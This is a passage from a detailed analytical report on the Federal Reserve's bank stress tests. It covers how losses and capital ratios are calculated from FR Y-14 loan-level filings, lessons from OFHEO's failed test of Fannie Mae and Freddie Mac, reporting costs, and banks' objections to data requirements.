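Staff estimate losses on most other positions from the sensitivities that banks report. For example, if a bank reports that it would lose $2 million for every 0.01 percentage point rise in five-year interest rates, its estimated loss from a shock that raises those rates by 1.5 percentage points is $300 million.

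That multiplication is accurate only if losses grow in proportion to the price change. Losses on options often don't, so for share prices, currencies and most credit positions, banks report a grid of gains and losses at several sizes of price change. If a bank reported a loss of $100 million for a 20% fall in share prices and $400 million for a 40% fall, staff would take the midpoint, $250 million, as the loss for a 30% fall.

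The Federal Reserve's *Market Risk Models* (2025) describes its trading loss model as a "simple calculator". The model assumes that banks' pricing systems are accurate and that banks have reported every position. It also applies the same shock to all shares within a country, so it doesn't project a larger loss for a bank that holds unusually risky ones. The Board's policy allows staff to use banks' own estimates where a supervisory model isn't possible or appropriate, and the Federal Reserve gives trading sensitivities as an example.

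The dependence is even clearer for derivatives, whose value falls when a trading partner looks less likely to pay, because the bank supplies every term in the calculation. As with loans, staff multiply the expected exposure to each partner by its PD and LGD, but they then discount the result to today's value.

Banks with large trading or custody businesses must also survive the default of the trading partner that would cost them most. Suppose that partner would owe a bank $3 billion after the shock, and the bank has $500 million of insurance against the default. The Federal Reserve assumes that the bank recovers 10% of the remaining $2.5 billion, which leaves a loss of $2.25 billion. It then subtracts from this loss any fall in value it has already counted for that partner's derivatives.

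### From losses to a capital ratio

Staff combine the loan estimates into a loss rate for each portfolio and multiply it by the portfolio's total balance. The balance comes from a separate schedule of the FR Y-14Q, which staff compare with the bank's public financial report, the FR Y-9C. If the FR Y-9C shows $200.1 billion of loans and the FR Y-14Q shows $200 billion, they multiply the balances by 1.0005. The Federal Reserve may demand a corrected filing if the gap exceeds 0.1%, according to its *Aggregation Models* (2025).

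The supervisor calculates the loss rate from the detailed records and applies it to the total balances the bank reports. If a bank leaves a loan out of the detailed file but includes it in its balances, the portfolio's average loss rate still applies to that loan. However, omitting an unusually bad loan could lower that average.

The Federal Reserve also assumes that the bank keeps lending and that its balance sheet stays the same size. One bank could improve its capital ratio by cutting back, but if every bank did so, the recession would get worse.

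Loan losses reduce income through provisions, the amounts a bank sets aside for bad loans. The calculation for each quarter is:

provision = losses this quarter + change in the allowance + adjustment for the starting gap

The Federal Reserve sets the allowance, the reserve against future losses, equal to the losses it projects for the next four quarters. The loss models therefore run for 13 quarters, four more than the test itself. The bank's actual allowance at the start is usually much smaller than the Federal Reserve's figure, because it reflects current conditions instead of a severe recession. Staff spread the difference evenly over the nine quarters of the test.

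A hypothetical bank loses $1 billion in each of the test's nine quarters and starts with an allowance of $2.2 billion. The Federal Reserve's figure for the allowance is $4 billion, and spreading the $1.8 billion gap over the nine quarters adds $200 million to each quarter's charge to income. The total charge is $10.8 billion, compared with losses of $9 billion.

Charge-offs need a further adjustment here because banks write loans off some time after borrowers default. The Federal Reserve has proposed multiplying projected charge-offs by 1.15 when it calculates the allowance for most of the portfolios it models this way. It compared defaults with charge-offs around the 2008 crisis and chose the highest ratio, from March 2008.

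Staff then add the bank's projected revenue and subtract its expenses, provisions and trading losses. Most of the revenue and expense equations use bank-wide figures and the bank's recent performance rather than loan records. The Federal Reserve applies a 21% tax rate and assigns trading losses from the market shock to the first quarter.

A bank with $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets starts with a capital ratio of 12%. In the first quarter it might earn $3 billion after expenses, set aside $6 billion for bad loans and lose $4 billion on trading. It would then lose $7 billion before tax and about $5.5 billion after it, ignoring limits on tax relief, and its ratio would fall to 10.9%. Staff repeat the calculation for the remaining quarters to find the lowest ratio.

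The Federal Reserve publishes its loss estimates in much less detail than the data behind them. *Appendix A* to the 2026 results shows $10 billion of projected loan losses for one bank, or 7.3% of its loans, divided among seven loan types. The loss rate is 9.4% for commercial property loans and 0.9% for first mortgages. More than half of the losses, $5.4 billion, come from consumer loans other than mortgages and credit cards. Banks report these other consumer loans to the Federal Reserve in segments rather than loan by loan.

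Revenue can also outweigh changes in loan losses. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), loan losses reduced capital by more in the 2026 test than in the 2025 test, after balances grew by about 10% and parts of the scenario became harsher. Yet the combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in the previous test, partly because banks had earned more interest in 2025 and the revenue equations carry recent earnings forward into the scenario's recession. The two figures are not fully comparable because ten more banks took part in the 2026 test.

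## The case for loan-by-loan collection and how well results support it

The Federal Reserve applies the same models to every bank, although some commenters on its draft policy wanted a test tailored to each one. It replied in its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) that a common model can still capture differences in risk if staff fit it to sufficiently detailed records from many banks.

Without that detail, staff have to account for differences between banks in some other way. Suppose one bank's credit card losses have run 1 percentage point above the industry's for years. From totals alone, staff can't tell whether the bank lends to riskier customers or is worse at collecting debts. They could add a fixed effect, a term in the equation that raises this bank's projected losses by the extra point, but the term would stay even if the bank had since closed its riskiest accounts. With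 account records, staff can link the extra losses to particular kinds of customer, so the projection falls when those customers leave. The Board generally avoids fixed effects for individual banks but makes exceptions where it lacks detailed data.

Missing data can also increase the capital a bank must hold. When Federal Reserve staff know too little about a portfolio, they assume a high loss rate. For corporate loans with no committed balance on file, they use the 90th percentile of losses, so a bank with good loans has a reason to document them. Gaps in the data can also leave staff relying on a bank's own estimate, which makes their assessment somewhat less independent.

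### New questions for old records

Because the Federal Reserve keeps the loan records, it can apply a new model or scenario to them without asking the banks for the data again. Before adopting a new model, staff run it on the data and scenarios from earlier tests. If the new model would change any bank's capital ratio by 0.5 percentage points or more, the Federal Reserve treats the change as highly material and generally phases it in, averaging the old and new estimates in the first year.

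For the trading book, by contrast, banks do much of the calculation themselves. In 2024 the Board proposed that banks submit data for every market shock it might run in a year, including exploratory ones that don't affect capital requirements. One commenter asked for a limit of two exploratory shocks a year because of the work involved. The Federal Reserve dropped the proposal in May 2026, citing the burden. Running a second recession scenario for mortgages requires no such filing, since the facts about each mortgage are the same whatever house prices the scenario assumes.

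Supervisors also hope that detailed records will alert them to new risks sooner. The Board made this argument for the new covenant field, calling a broken covenant an "early warning signal" of distress. A breach gives the lender contractual rights, much as a missed payment does, but it happens earlier. The Board said the finer categories for nondepository financial institutions (NDFIs) would help it understand the risks these borrowers pose to the largest banks. It expects the new fee data to help it project banks' income from loans.

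All of this is plausible, but the Board offered no figures for how often a breach leads to default or how much the new fields would change a loss estimate. Examiners can use the fields to look for broken covenants as soon as the first filings arrive in 2027, but modellers will need several years of data on breaches and defaults, preferably including a recession, before they can estimate how much weight to give covenants.

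### What researchers have found in the records

Economists with access to the FR Y-14 have found patterns that totals would have hidden. *Bank Liquidity Provision across the Firm Size Distribution* (Chodorow-Reich, Darmouni and colleagues, 2022) uses the corporate loan records to compare the credit lines of small and large firms. Small firms had credit lines with shorter terms, posted more collateral, paid higher interest rates and had already drawn a larger share of their credit limits. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, large firms drew heavily on their lines while small firms did not, despite needing the money. Government-backed loans from the Paycheck Protection Program made up part of the shortfall.

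A supervisor who knew only the total of undrawn credit would have got this wrong, because much of the credit promised to small firms was not really available to them in a crisis. Lenders could refuse to renew short-term credit lines or use other rights to limit borrowing. The finding also gives some reason to doubt the corporate model's use of the same drawdown rate for small and large companies. This evidence is indirect, because the model requires the amount companies draw before they default, and most firms in the study did not default. The schedule's $1 million minimum also excludes the smallest credit lines.

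*Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market* (Crosignani and Prazad, 2024) concludes that after the pandemic, banks with weaker capital extended the maturities of troubled commercial real estate (CRE) mortgages to avoid writing them off. The paper estimates that this crowded out new lending, reducing new commercial mortgages by roughly 5% from early 2022. The extensions also left a large volume of loans due to mature soon, equal to 27% of bank capital at the end of 2023.

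Default totals are a poor guide to "extend and pretend", because a loan that the bank extends doesn't default at maturity. Researchers who follow the same loan from quarter to quarter can see its maturity date move, but not the banker's motive. Extending a loan may be sensible if an office building has temporarily lost a tenant, so evidence that banks are "pretending" depends on the pattern across many loans and banks.

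The records have also helped measure bank lending to NDFIs, even before the new fields. In *Bank Lending to Private Credit*, Berrospide, Cai and colleagues (2025) identified the private credit funds among banks' corporate borrowers and estimated large banks' commitments to them at about $95 billion at the end of 2024.

Each of these three studies had at least one author working in the Federal Reserve System. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the data are confidential. None of the studies was designed to test whether loan-level data would have made a stress test more accurate.

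Federal Reserve staff have used the filings to correct assumptions in the models. Banks hold some corporate loans at market value, and the 2025 model for these loans assumed that a borrower would draw all of its unused credit before defaulting. Staff used data from the wholesale schedule to examine how borrowers had actually used their credit lines, and the Federal Reserve proposed a rate of 65% instead. It also proposed reducing the loss given default (LGD) from 75% to 50%, based on other data on defaults since 1989. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) adopted lower assumptions for both in that year's test.

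Take a hypothetical $10 million credit line with $4 million drawn. Under the old assumptions the borrower would owe $10 million at default and the bank would lose $7.5 million. With a 65% drawdown rate, the borrower would owe $7.9 million:

$4 million + 0.65 × $6 million = $7.9 million

At the old LGD, the loss would fall to about $5.9 million. The lower LGD would reduce it further, to $3.95 million. The recovery data account for more than half of the total reduction and the filings alone for more than $1.5 million, so better data do not necessarily raise a bank's requirement.

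Staff found an error in the other direction for car leases, which the 2025 model treated as if they never lost money. In the quarterly filings, banks' loss rates on leases were only slightly lower than on car loans, so the Federal Reserve proposed using the same rate for both. Leases make up only 2% of the combined balances. Banks report leases in segments rather than one by one, so this example supports separating products but doesn't show a need for individual records.

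### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Finding a pattern in loan records is easier than forecasting losses from them. Before the financial crisis, US regulators had tried to forecast losses with a stress test that set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. In mid-2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade developing the test, which took effect in 2002. That year, in a series called Fannie Mae Papers, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors judged that the risk of insolvency for companies that met the standard was "effectively zero".

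Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed OFHEO's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. They did not have the companies' own loan files, so they used commercial records of individual mortgages and selected those that either company held or guaranteed. Average loan sizes, interest rates and loan-to-value ratios in this sample were broadly similar to those for all of the companies' loans.

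They first gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, to separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of the mortgages outstanding at the end of 2007 would default within two years, when about 2% did. The prediction for 2008 was also around 0.5%, and the actual figure was 2.5%.

OFHEO had estimated its equations from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. Its model included the loan-to-value ratio, but the weight it used became obsolete over the following decade as a high ratio became a stronger predictor of default. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had borrowed more than 90% of the house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were sixteen times as likely.

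Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of loans. This roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006. In a third version, they added credit scores, the quality of the borrower's paperwork, county unemployment and county house prices. That version predicted the sharp rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but it predicted too many defaults from 2008 to 2010.

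In the third version, county unemployment and county house prices improved the default forecasts most, while credit scores and paperwork added little. To use the county data, a supervisor needs to know where each house is, but doesn't need the borrower's complete financial history. This result is limited because the researchers knew how house prices in each county had moved, whereas a supervisor designing a hypothetical recession has to guess.

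OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. It copied the path of house prices in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, in which prices fell 11% from their peak. National prices actually fell almost 18%. In the scenario, prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, so homeowners gained equity in the years when new mortgages are most likely to default.

The researchers calculated when each version would have shown that the two companies needed more than the legal minimum capital for guarantees, which was 0.45% of the loans:

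| Version of the model | Minimum exceeded, OFHEO's scenario | Minimum exceeded, actual fall in prices | Estimated loss in Q3 2008, OFHEO's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.51% |
| Updated every quarter | Q4 2007 | Around Q1 2007 | 1.7% |
| Updated, with extra variables | Q2 2007 | By Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

Updating the equations would have given three more quarters of warning, and so would using a realistic fall in house prices with the old equations. The extra variables would have added another two quarters in OFHEO's scenario. With all three changes, the warning would have come about two years before the government stepped in.

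The extra variables also more than doubled the estimated loss in the third quarter of 2008, though this is hard to interpret. The ten-year default forecasts from the second and third versions looked very similar, so the difference in losses presumably comes from the timing of defaults or how quickly other borrowers repaid.

OFHEO had data on the companies' individual loans, so a lack of loan-level data does not explain much of the failure. To save computing time, it grouped loans with similar traits, such as age, size, interest rate and region. This may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When Frame and colleagues fitted OFHEO's equations to individual loans from 1994 to 2000, nearly all the weights had the same sign as OFHEO's and most were of similar size. The two sets of loans came from different sources and mostly different years, so this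 is only a rough test of grouping.

The test also covered only loans already on the books, a problem that no version of the model solved. More than half of the two companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even with the best equations and the actual fall in house prices, the test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers did not find plausible. In 2002 the GAO (then the General Accounting Office) had advised OFHEO against including future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative.

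The Federal Reserve avoids part of this problem by assuming that banks keep lending through the recession. It also receives data on new mortgages and card accounts in the monthly files soon after banks open them. But no filing can describe the loans a bank will make next year, which may be worse than its current loans.

### Why OFHEO did not update its model

OFHEO's failure to update its model may be a more useful warning to the Federal Reserve than anything about its data. A 1992 law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO published every equation and weight, and any significant change required another round of notice and comment. Frame and colleagues argue that this discouraged improvements and let the companies take risks that the published model did not capture well.

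The companies also had a great deal of political influence. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. In 2005, after OFHEO had investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, an initial version of its budget withheld the money until its director was replaced.

The Federal Reserve's plan to publish its models and take comments on material changes every year clearly resembles this arrangement, which makes Barr's worry that the tests will stagnate easier to understand. But under the 2019 policy, staff update the weights with new data each year and use them immediately, phasing in only changes to a model's design. If the Board keeps that distinction, it can take public comment on the design without being left with obsolete weights.

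The Federal Reserve hasn't always met its own standard. Banks were filing new card records every month, but the 2025 card model lacked data from 2020 onwards because the Federal Reserve had not re-estimated it since before then. This limited how much the newer records could improve the model's accuracy.

### Whether loan-level models forecast better

Frame and colleagues changed the age of the data and the choice of variables, but they did not compare loan-level models with coarser ones. Hale, Krainer and McCarthy (2015) did in *Aggregation Level in Stress-Testing Models*, using a large portfolio of home equity credit lines. They built models of individual loans, counties, segments defined by traits such as credit score, and the whole portfolio, then tested how well each predicted defaults.

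All the models could fit the historical data when the researchers used the full set of years. When the models had to forecast years that the researchers had held back, the loan-level models made large errors and predicted too few defaults. The county and whole-portfolio models did best on average. The county models were more reliable than the whole-portfolio models, in which small changes to the equations could produce large errors.

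The loan-level models had the most information, but most of the variation in a loan file is between borrowers. A loan-level equation may therefore be very good at ranking borrowers by risk while misjudging how far a recession would raise everyone's risk at once. A file with ten million loans over ten years still covers only one or two recessions, no matter how finely the data is split.

The study covers only one type of loan, so it doesn't settle whether models of individual loans give more accurate totals for mortgages or loans to companies. But it is evidence against the claim that they do so in general. Frame and colleagues' results are fairly consistent with this, since county data improved their forecasts more than credit scores did.

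Neither result is a good argument for collecting only totals. To build a county model, someone has to know which county each loan is in. A supervisor with loan records can group them by county this year and by loan-to-value ratio the next, then check which works better. If banks file only segments, the supervisor can use only the groups it chose when it designed the form, and those would have to be well chosen to avoid the problem in the earlier example of two loan pairs with the same average. The freedom to regroup loans is probably the strongest argument for loan-level collection, even where the best forecasting model is coarse.

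In *Quantification of model risk with an application to probability of default estimation*, Jacobs describes modeling segments as the predominant practice in corporate lending. Jacobs departs from it by modeling individual borrowers, using a long history of data on large companies from the rating agency Moody's.

The Federal Reserve has proposed making more use of loan-level records in some models and less in others. Its credit card proposal would make more use of them. The 2025 model sorted accounts into bins by credit score, credit limit, age and share of the limit in use. If one bin covered scores from 680 to 719, a rise from 680 to 719 would not change an account's projected loss, but a rise from 719 to 720 could change it sharply. The proposed model would use the exact values. The Federal Reserve says the bins gave reasonable results on average, so the change may mainly improve comparisons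 between banks with different customers, rather than the estimate of the industry's total loss.

For mortgages, the Federal Reserve wants less detail in some places. It plans to assume the same foreclosure period for every loan, partly because the factors used to estimate separate periods, such as the borrower's credit score and the change in state unemployment, made little difference to the result. Staff also propose to stop distinguishing loans in states where courts supervise foreclosure from loans elsewhere. Every loan would instead get the portfolio average, partly because state practices are hard to classify.

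In the corporate model, staff propose to combine narrow risk categories into broader ones based on credit ratings. The very safe and very risky ends of the scale have few borrowers, so estimates there can swing widely when one more defaults. The trade groups that object to over-aggregation want to add detail to the corporate and commercial property models by taking account of guarantors, who must repay if the borrower can't, according to FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Urge Fed to Revise Stress Test Framework*.

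The operational risk model suffers even more from having too few important events. Banks report each past loss in a separate row, but a few huge losses, many of them legal settlements after the 2007–2009 crisis, can largely determine the results. The Federal Reserve found that the equation linking operational losses to the economy performed inconsistently across recessions, and has proposed dropping it.

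In its summary of these changes, the Federal Reserve gives reasons for each one, often simplicity, stability or equal treatment of banks, but no forecast errors for the old and new versions. It explains why staff prefer a single foreclosure period, for example, without saying how much accuracy they expect to gain or lose. It also says that using only national data to produce projections would reduce accuracy, but again gives no figure.

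Global Credit Data's *Federal Reserve references GCD Data in Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* (2025) reports that the Federal Reserve compares its corporate loss-given-default model with outside data, the consortium's records of defaulted loans from more than 50 banks. The consortium has an interest in advertising this, but the comparison is sensible. It covers only how much lenders lose after a default and doesn't test whether the number of defaults is predicted correctly.

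Detailed records can at least make it easier to check a model afterwards. The Federal Reserve models some retail loans from charge-offs, and it says that limited data have made it hard to verify its adjustments for late charge-offs. With individual records, staff could compare the dates of each loan's default and charge-off.

A full test of the loan-level models would need a severe recession in which banks suffered heavy loan losses. Staff could then put the actual unemployment rates and house prices into the models, as Frame and colleagues did, and compare the results with the banks' actual losses. The Federal Reserve proposes to use card account data from June 2013 to June 2023 in its new model. The only recession in that period was the pandemic recession, which staff propose to treat as exceptional.

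## What the reporting costs and the case for collecting less

It is hard to say how much accuracy the Federal Reserve gains from loan-level records, but it publishes an estimate of what the filings cost. Before it changed the reports in May 2026, the Federal Reserve estimated that banks spent 761,839 hours a year on the FR Y-14, at a cost of $54,966,684. That was 10.1% of the paperwork burden of all the Board's information collections, and it fell on just 35 banks.

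More than half of the hours go on the monthly report:

| Task | Banks | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14M | 33 | 12 | 1,049 | 415,404 |
| FR Y-14Q | 35 | 4 | 1,865 | 261,100 |
| FR Y-14A | 35 | 1 | 1,373 | 48,055 |
| Attestation, a senior officer's signed statement about the filing | 8 | 1 | 2,560 | 20,480 |
| Updating automated systems | 35 | 1 | 480 | 16,800 |
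| Total | | | | 761,839 |

The average is about 21,800 hours and $1.6 million per bank, equivalent to the full-time work of ten or eleven people. At the Board's rates, a bank that files all three reports and an attestation spends about 24,500 hours, while one that files neither the monthly report nor an attestation spends about 9,300. The Board also allows 7,200 hours for a new filer to set up its reporting, but it expected no new filers.

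These figures suggest that how often banks file may matter more than how many fields they fill in. If banks filed the monthly report four times a year instead of twelve, and each filing took as long as it does now, they would save about 277,000 hours, or 36% of the total. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a file covering three months of payments would take longer to check. The Federal Reserve would also take longer to find out that borrowers were falling behind. Its summary of comments on its latest changes includes no request for a quarterly version of the monthly report.

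Those changes add 12,989 hours, or 1.7%, for a new total of 774,828. The increase averages about 370 hours per bank, which would cost each bank about $27,000 more a year at the same hourly cost.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Board estimates the hours spent on reporting by multiplying the number of banks by the number of filings and the average time per filing. The total cost works out to about $72 an hour, so it appears to cover little besides staff time. Banks may also pay for software and consultants, and the Federal Reserve spends money checking and storing the records.

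Some of the estimated hours look low. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo to the Board by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), puts the supporting documents for the annual report at over 10,000 pages per bank on average. The official estimate for the whole annual report is 1,373 hours, which is about eight minutes a page even if no time is spent on the projections. Banks may be sending documents they would keep anyway, in which case filing them takes little extra work. But the estimate can't include much of the time it takes to write them.

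The estimate for the new loan categories is also questionable. When the Federal Reserve replaced one category of loans to nondepository financial institutions (NDFIs) with five, it estimated no extra hours, because banks would only be reporting an existing item differently. But banks still have to assign each loan to one of the five categories, which probably takes some extra work. The addition may be slight, since banks use the same categories in their public statements.

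The Board allows each bank 480 hours a year, or 12 weeks of one person's time, for all changes to automated systems. Between June 2024 and November 2025, it published four proposals to change the reports. Banks had to work out how these fitted together, sometimes when more than one affected the same field.

The Board also has an interest in a low estimate, because it wants the data. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the forms that federal agencies send out, but in 1984 it delegated to the Board the power to approve its own forms. Public comment is therefore an important outside check. Commenters on the 2024 proposal called many items burdensome, but the Board's summary of their letters includes no estimate in hours or dollars. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the official figure is slightly too low or much too low.

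Even if the true cost were ten times the official figure, or about $16 million per bank, it would be small next to the capital at stake. Aiken and colleagues estimated that the model and scenario changes proposed in 2025 would have reduced stress capital buffers by an average of 0.23 percentage points in the 2024 and 2025 tests, a decrease they called negligible. With that reduction, a hypothetical bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $1.15 billion less capital. If equity cost the bank just 1 percentage point a year more than debt, it would save $11.5 million a year, about seven times the average official cost of filing.

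Banks therefore have much more to gain from changes to the models than from shorter forms. For the same reason, a field that clearly improves the loss estimate is probably worth what it costs to report. The total cost is a good argument for dropping fields that nobody uses, but a weak one against the FR Y-14 as a whole.

### The banks' objections

Most of the banks' complaints are about particular fields and deadlines. The 2024 proposal drew six letters: three from financial industry groups, one from a banking organization and two from organizations associated with small business investment companies (funds that invest in small firms). According to the Federal Reserve, its staff then met with banks, industry advocates and a law firm, who supported some of the changes and repeated their objections to others.

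The proposed timetable was tight. Comments closed on 20 August 2024, and the Board wanted the first quarterly and monthly data to be as of 30 September, 41 days later. Commenters said banks needed time to change their systems, test them and check the results, and one said that four quarters after the final notice would be enough for most items.

The Board replied that it needed the data promptly to address emerging risks. It published the final notice in May 2026, 21 months after comments closed, and gave banks a little over seven months before most of the changes took effect. After taking that long itself, the Board could probably have given banks the full year, though they had known roughly what was coming since June 2024.

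Banks also object to reporting nearly the same thing under different definitions. The FR Y-14 proposal defined loans modified for borrowers in financial difficulty differently from the FR Y-9C, the bank's public financial report. A commenter pointed this out, and the Board adopted the FR Y-9C definition.

A smaller inconsistency is that ZIP codes and loss-given-default figures still have different number formats in different schedules. The Board said only that it would consider the point in future revisions. A bank may have to build and test a separate conversion for each format, and each conversion can introduce errors.

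Unclear instructions are a more serious problem because they make banks' data harder to compare. When the Board added twelve types of collateral to the corporate loan schedule, commenters asked for definitions. The Board replied that the options were clear and told banks to use their best understanding.

The final notice contains a contradiction. The Board had proposed four common assumptions for measuring how a derivative's value responds to doubts about whether the other party will pay. A commenter asked what two of them meant, including "no gains from netting" (netting means offsetting what two firms owe each other). The Board agreed that those two were ambiguous and said it would use only the other two, a 10-day margin period and no credit downgrade triggers. But in the next paragraph it tells banks to assume a 10-day margin period and "no gains from netting". A bank can't tell from the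 notice whether the second assumption should be no downgrade triggers or no gains from netting.

Commenters also objected to fields that banks don't use in lending. One pointed out that banks don't always rely on an NDFI's financial data to approve a loan, and don't always keep collecting it afterwards. For example, a bank that lends against a fund's assets may care about their value but have little use for the fund's net income. It would have to ask the borrower for the missing figures, which would take both parties' time.

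This objection is reasonable but isn't decisive. Lenders can all overlook the same risk, and a supervisor who collects only what they already use would overlook it too. The supervisor also wants to add up risks across banks, which no single lender needs to do. But the supervisor learns very little from a field that most banks leave blank because they don't have the information.

### What the Board kept and dropped

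The Board changed its proposal substantially in response. These are some of the main items in dispute:

| Proposed item | Objection | Outcome in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial data on NDFI borrowers | Banks don't always collect or use the data | Kept, with exemptions for special purpose entities and some other borrowers |
| Financial sponsors of corporate borrowers | Definition too broad | Kept, with a 25% ownership minimum |
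| Loan covenants | Data may not be in banks' financial systems, and violations are hard to define | Kept for financial covenants only |
| Loan fees | Fee structures vary, so consistent reporting would be hard | Kept for fees charged, dropped for fees collected |
| Amortization (the repayment schedule) of corporate loans | Burden with little benefit | Dropped |
| Extra year-end filing on trading partners | Almost the same data as the existing fourth-quarter filing | Dropped |
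| Totals for mortgages closed out after default | Conflicting instructions | Dropped |

The Board mostly kept items it could connect to a specific risk or to a bank's income. It conceded where commenters showed that an item would repeat existing data or reveal very little. For example, the proposed mortgage totals were meant to include foreclosed houses, but the schedule's general instructions excluded them, so most of the loans the Board wanted to measure would have been missing.

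Some comments improved the data without reducing how much the Board collects. The Board had proposed to measure the size of healthcare properties in square feet. A commenter explained that the industry counts beds, and the Board changed the unit. The Board also reduced the work for new filers, who will now have to supply only five years of past data on household lending and revenue.

Neither side offered the numbers needed to judge a particular field. The Board's notice gives the total added hours but doesn't divide them among the covenant, sponsor, fee and NDFI items. The Board explained the benefits of those fields but didn't estimate them either. The bargaining probably removed some poor items, but without those numbers nobody could tell whether the remaining ones were worth their cost.

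The Board may still ask banks for data after dropping an item from the form. It said that data on exploratory market shocks were "not needed at this time", but it has collected such data through a separate request before. It also told commenters several times that it could request supplemental information if necessary. A special request spares banks from filing a field every quarter for years, but it may come at short notice and require data their systems don't produce.

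Commenters sometimes asked for more data. One wanted fields showing how much of a corporate loan, if any, a bank had insured with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults. The Board declined for the time being. Another wanted the loss rate for small business investment companies adjusted further, and suggested collecting the split between debt and shares in those companies' investments to support the change.

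Banks have a reason to welcome a field that could reduce their estimated losses, so their views on which fields are too burdensome are not a neutral guide to which are useful. The information is still relevant, since a loss estimate that ignores a genuine hedge is too high. The finer distinctions that SIFMA and other industry groups want in the models would also be difficult to make with less detailed data.

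### The proposal to end supporting documents

In October 2025, the Board proposed to stop requiring the supporting documents in the annual report. These explain the methods behind a bank's own projections. Aiken and colleagues wrote that supervisors no longer needed much of this material to assess the filings. If all 35 banks each sent 10,000 pages, supervisors would receive 350,000 pages a year and probably could not read most of them closely.

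Supervisors would lose some information. If a bank projects unusually low losses, its figures alone don't show whether its loans are good or its assumptions are generous. Under the proposal, supervisors could still request similar documents from a particular bank when reviewing its capital plan. But they would first have to notice that something looked wrong, and the time the bank spent answering wouldn't count toward the FR Y-14 estimate.

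Even so, this seems a sensible cut. The capital buffer comes from the Federal Reserve's own models, so ending the routine filing wouldn't change how staff calculate it. Supervisors would mainly lose a standing record of how each bank plans its capital, and they could ask banks for the important parts. The annual report accounts for only 6% of the estimated hours, but the saving could be larger if that estimate leaves out most of the time spent writing it.

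The proposal would also remove about 20 fields on home equity lending that staff do not need for modelling or for judging the risk of a credit line. A commenter on the 2024 proposal had asked the Board to drop some mailing details from the file that matches first and second mortgages, and the Federal Reserve noted that the 2025 proposal covered those details too.

If the Federal Reserve stops collecting a field and later discovers that it needs the information, its records will have a gap. It could ask banks to fill the gap from their archives, much as it asks new filers for past data, but banks may no longer have what they stopped reporting. Losing a mailing address would hardly matter, but losing a fact about the borrower that might help predict default in a recession unlike the last one would matter more.

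Other parts of the proposal would require banks to report more about their hedges and about agreements to share credit card revenue and losses with partner companies. Banks would also report private equity investments somewhat differently, because the stress test now applies the recession scenario to those investments instead of the market shock. Aiken and colleagues give how many pages banks would save but not the net change in hours.

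Simplifying the test can also create work for banks. The market shock has more than 20,000 price and rate changes, and staff proposed to model only about 2,300. Because banks have built systems to process the longer list, staff planned to keep publishing all the values for at least the 2026 test to give banks time to adjust.

### The September 2026 rules

A separate proposal in April 2025 would have averaged each bank's results over two years. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it would also make "targeted changes to streamline" the data it collects for the stress test, and the proposal's full text included changes to all three FR Y-14 reports.

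On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced final changes to the stress test, intended to make the test more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the two final rules largely match the 2025 proposals. The article covers public comment, scenarios, the test calendar and averaging but doesn't mention the FR Y-14, so it doesn't show whether the Board ended the supporting documents, retired the home equity fields or adopted the new data on hedges and credit cards.

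The reporting changes may not have gone through as proposed. In May the Board had dropped or narrowed many of the items in its 2024 proposal, though it adopted most of the rest. A bank preparing its next annual filing needs to know what the final reporting instructions require, and it can't infer that from a general resemblance between the rules and the proposals.

The rules could affect the reporting even without adding a field. The 2025 proposal would have moved the starting date of the stress test from 31 December to 30 September, and 鲍 reports that the final rules do change the calendar. If the Board kept the proposed date, staff would begin with the third-quarter filings, which arrive in November, instead of the year-end filings, which arrive in February. Banks would need to have a different quarter's data ready for the test that sets their capital.

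Banks with large trading books will also face two market shocks a year, and the one that produces the larger loss will count. Federal Reserve staff can apply a second shock to the sensitivities that banks have already reported. But banks calculate their exposures to trading partners under the shock themselves, so they may have to do that work twice. The Board spared banks similar work in May when it dropped its plan for exploratory shocks, but this second shock can change a bank's capital requirement.

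Until now, banks have campaigned mainly over how the Federal Reserve sets that requirement. In December 2024, industry groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued for more transparency and a greater say in the rules. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the September 2026 changes, saying public participation would help make the test more accurate. By contrast, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would remove the direct link between a loan record and a bank's capital requirement, but supervisors would still need detailed data to challenge what a bank told them.

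## Errors, resubmissions and the penalty for bad data

A supervisor who wants to challenge a bank's figures needs records that are mostly right, and a bank with millions of accounts can get them wrong without anyone intending it. (An over-generous risk rating is a separate problem, because a rating is a judgement.)

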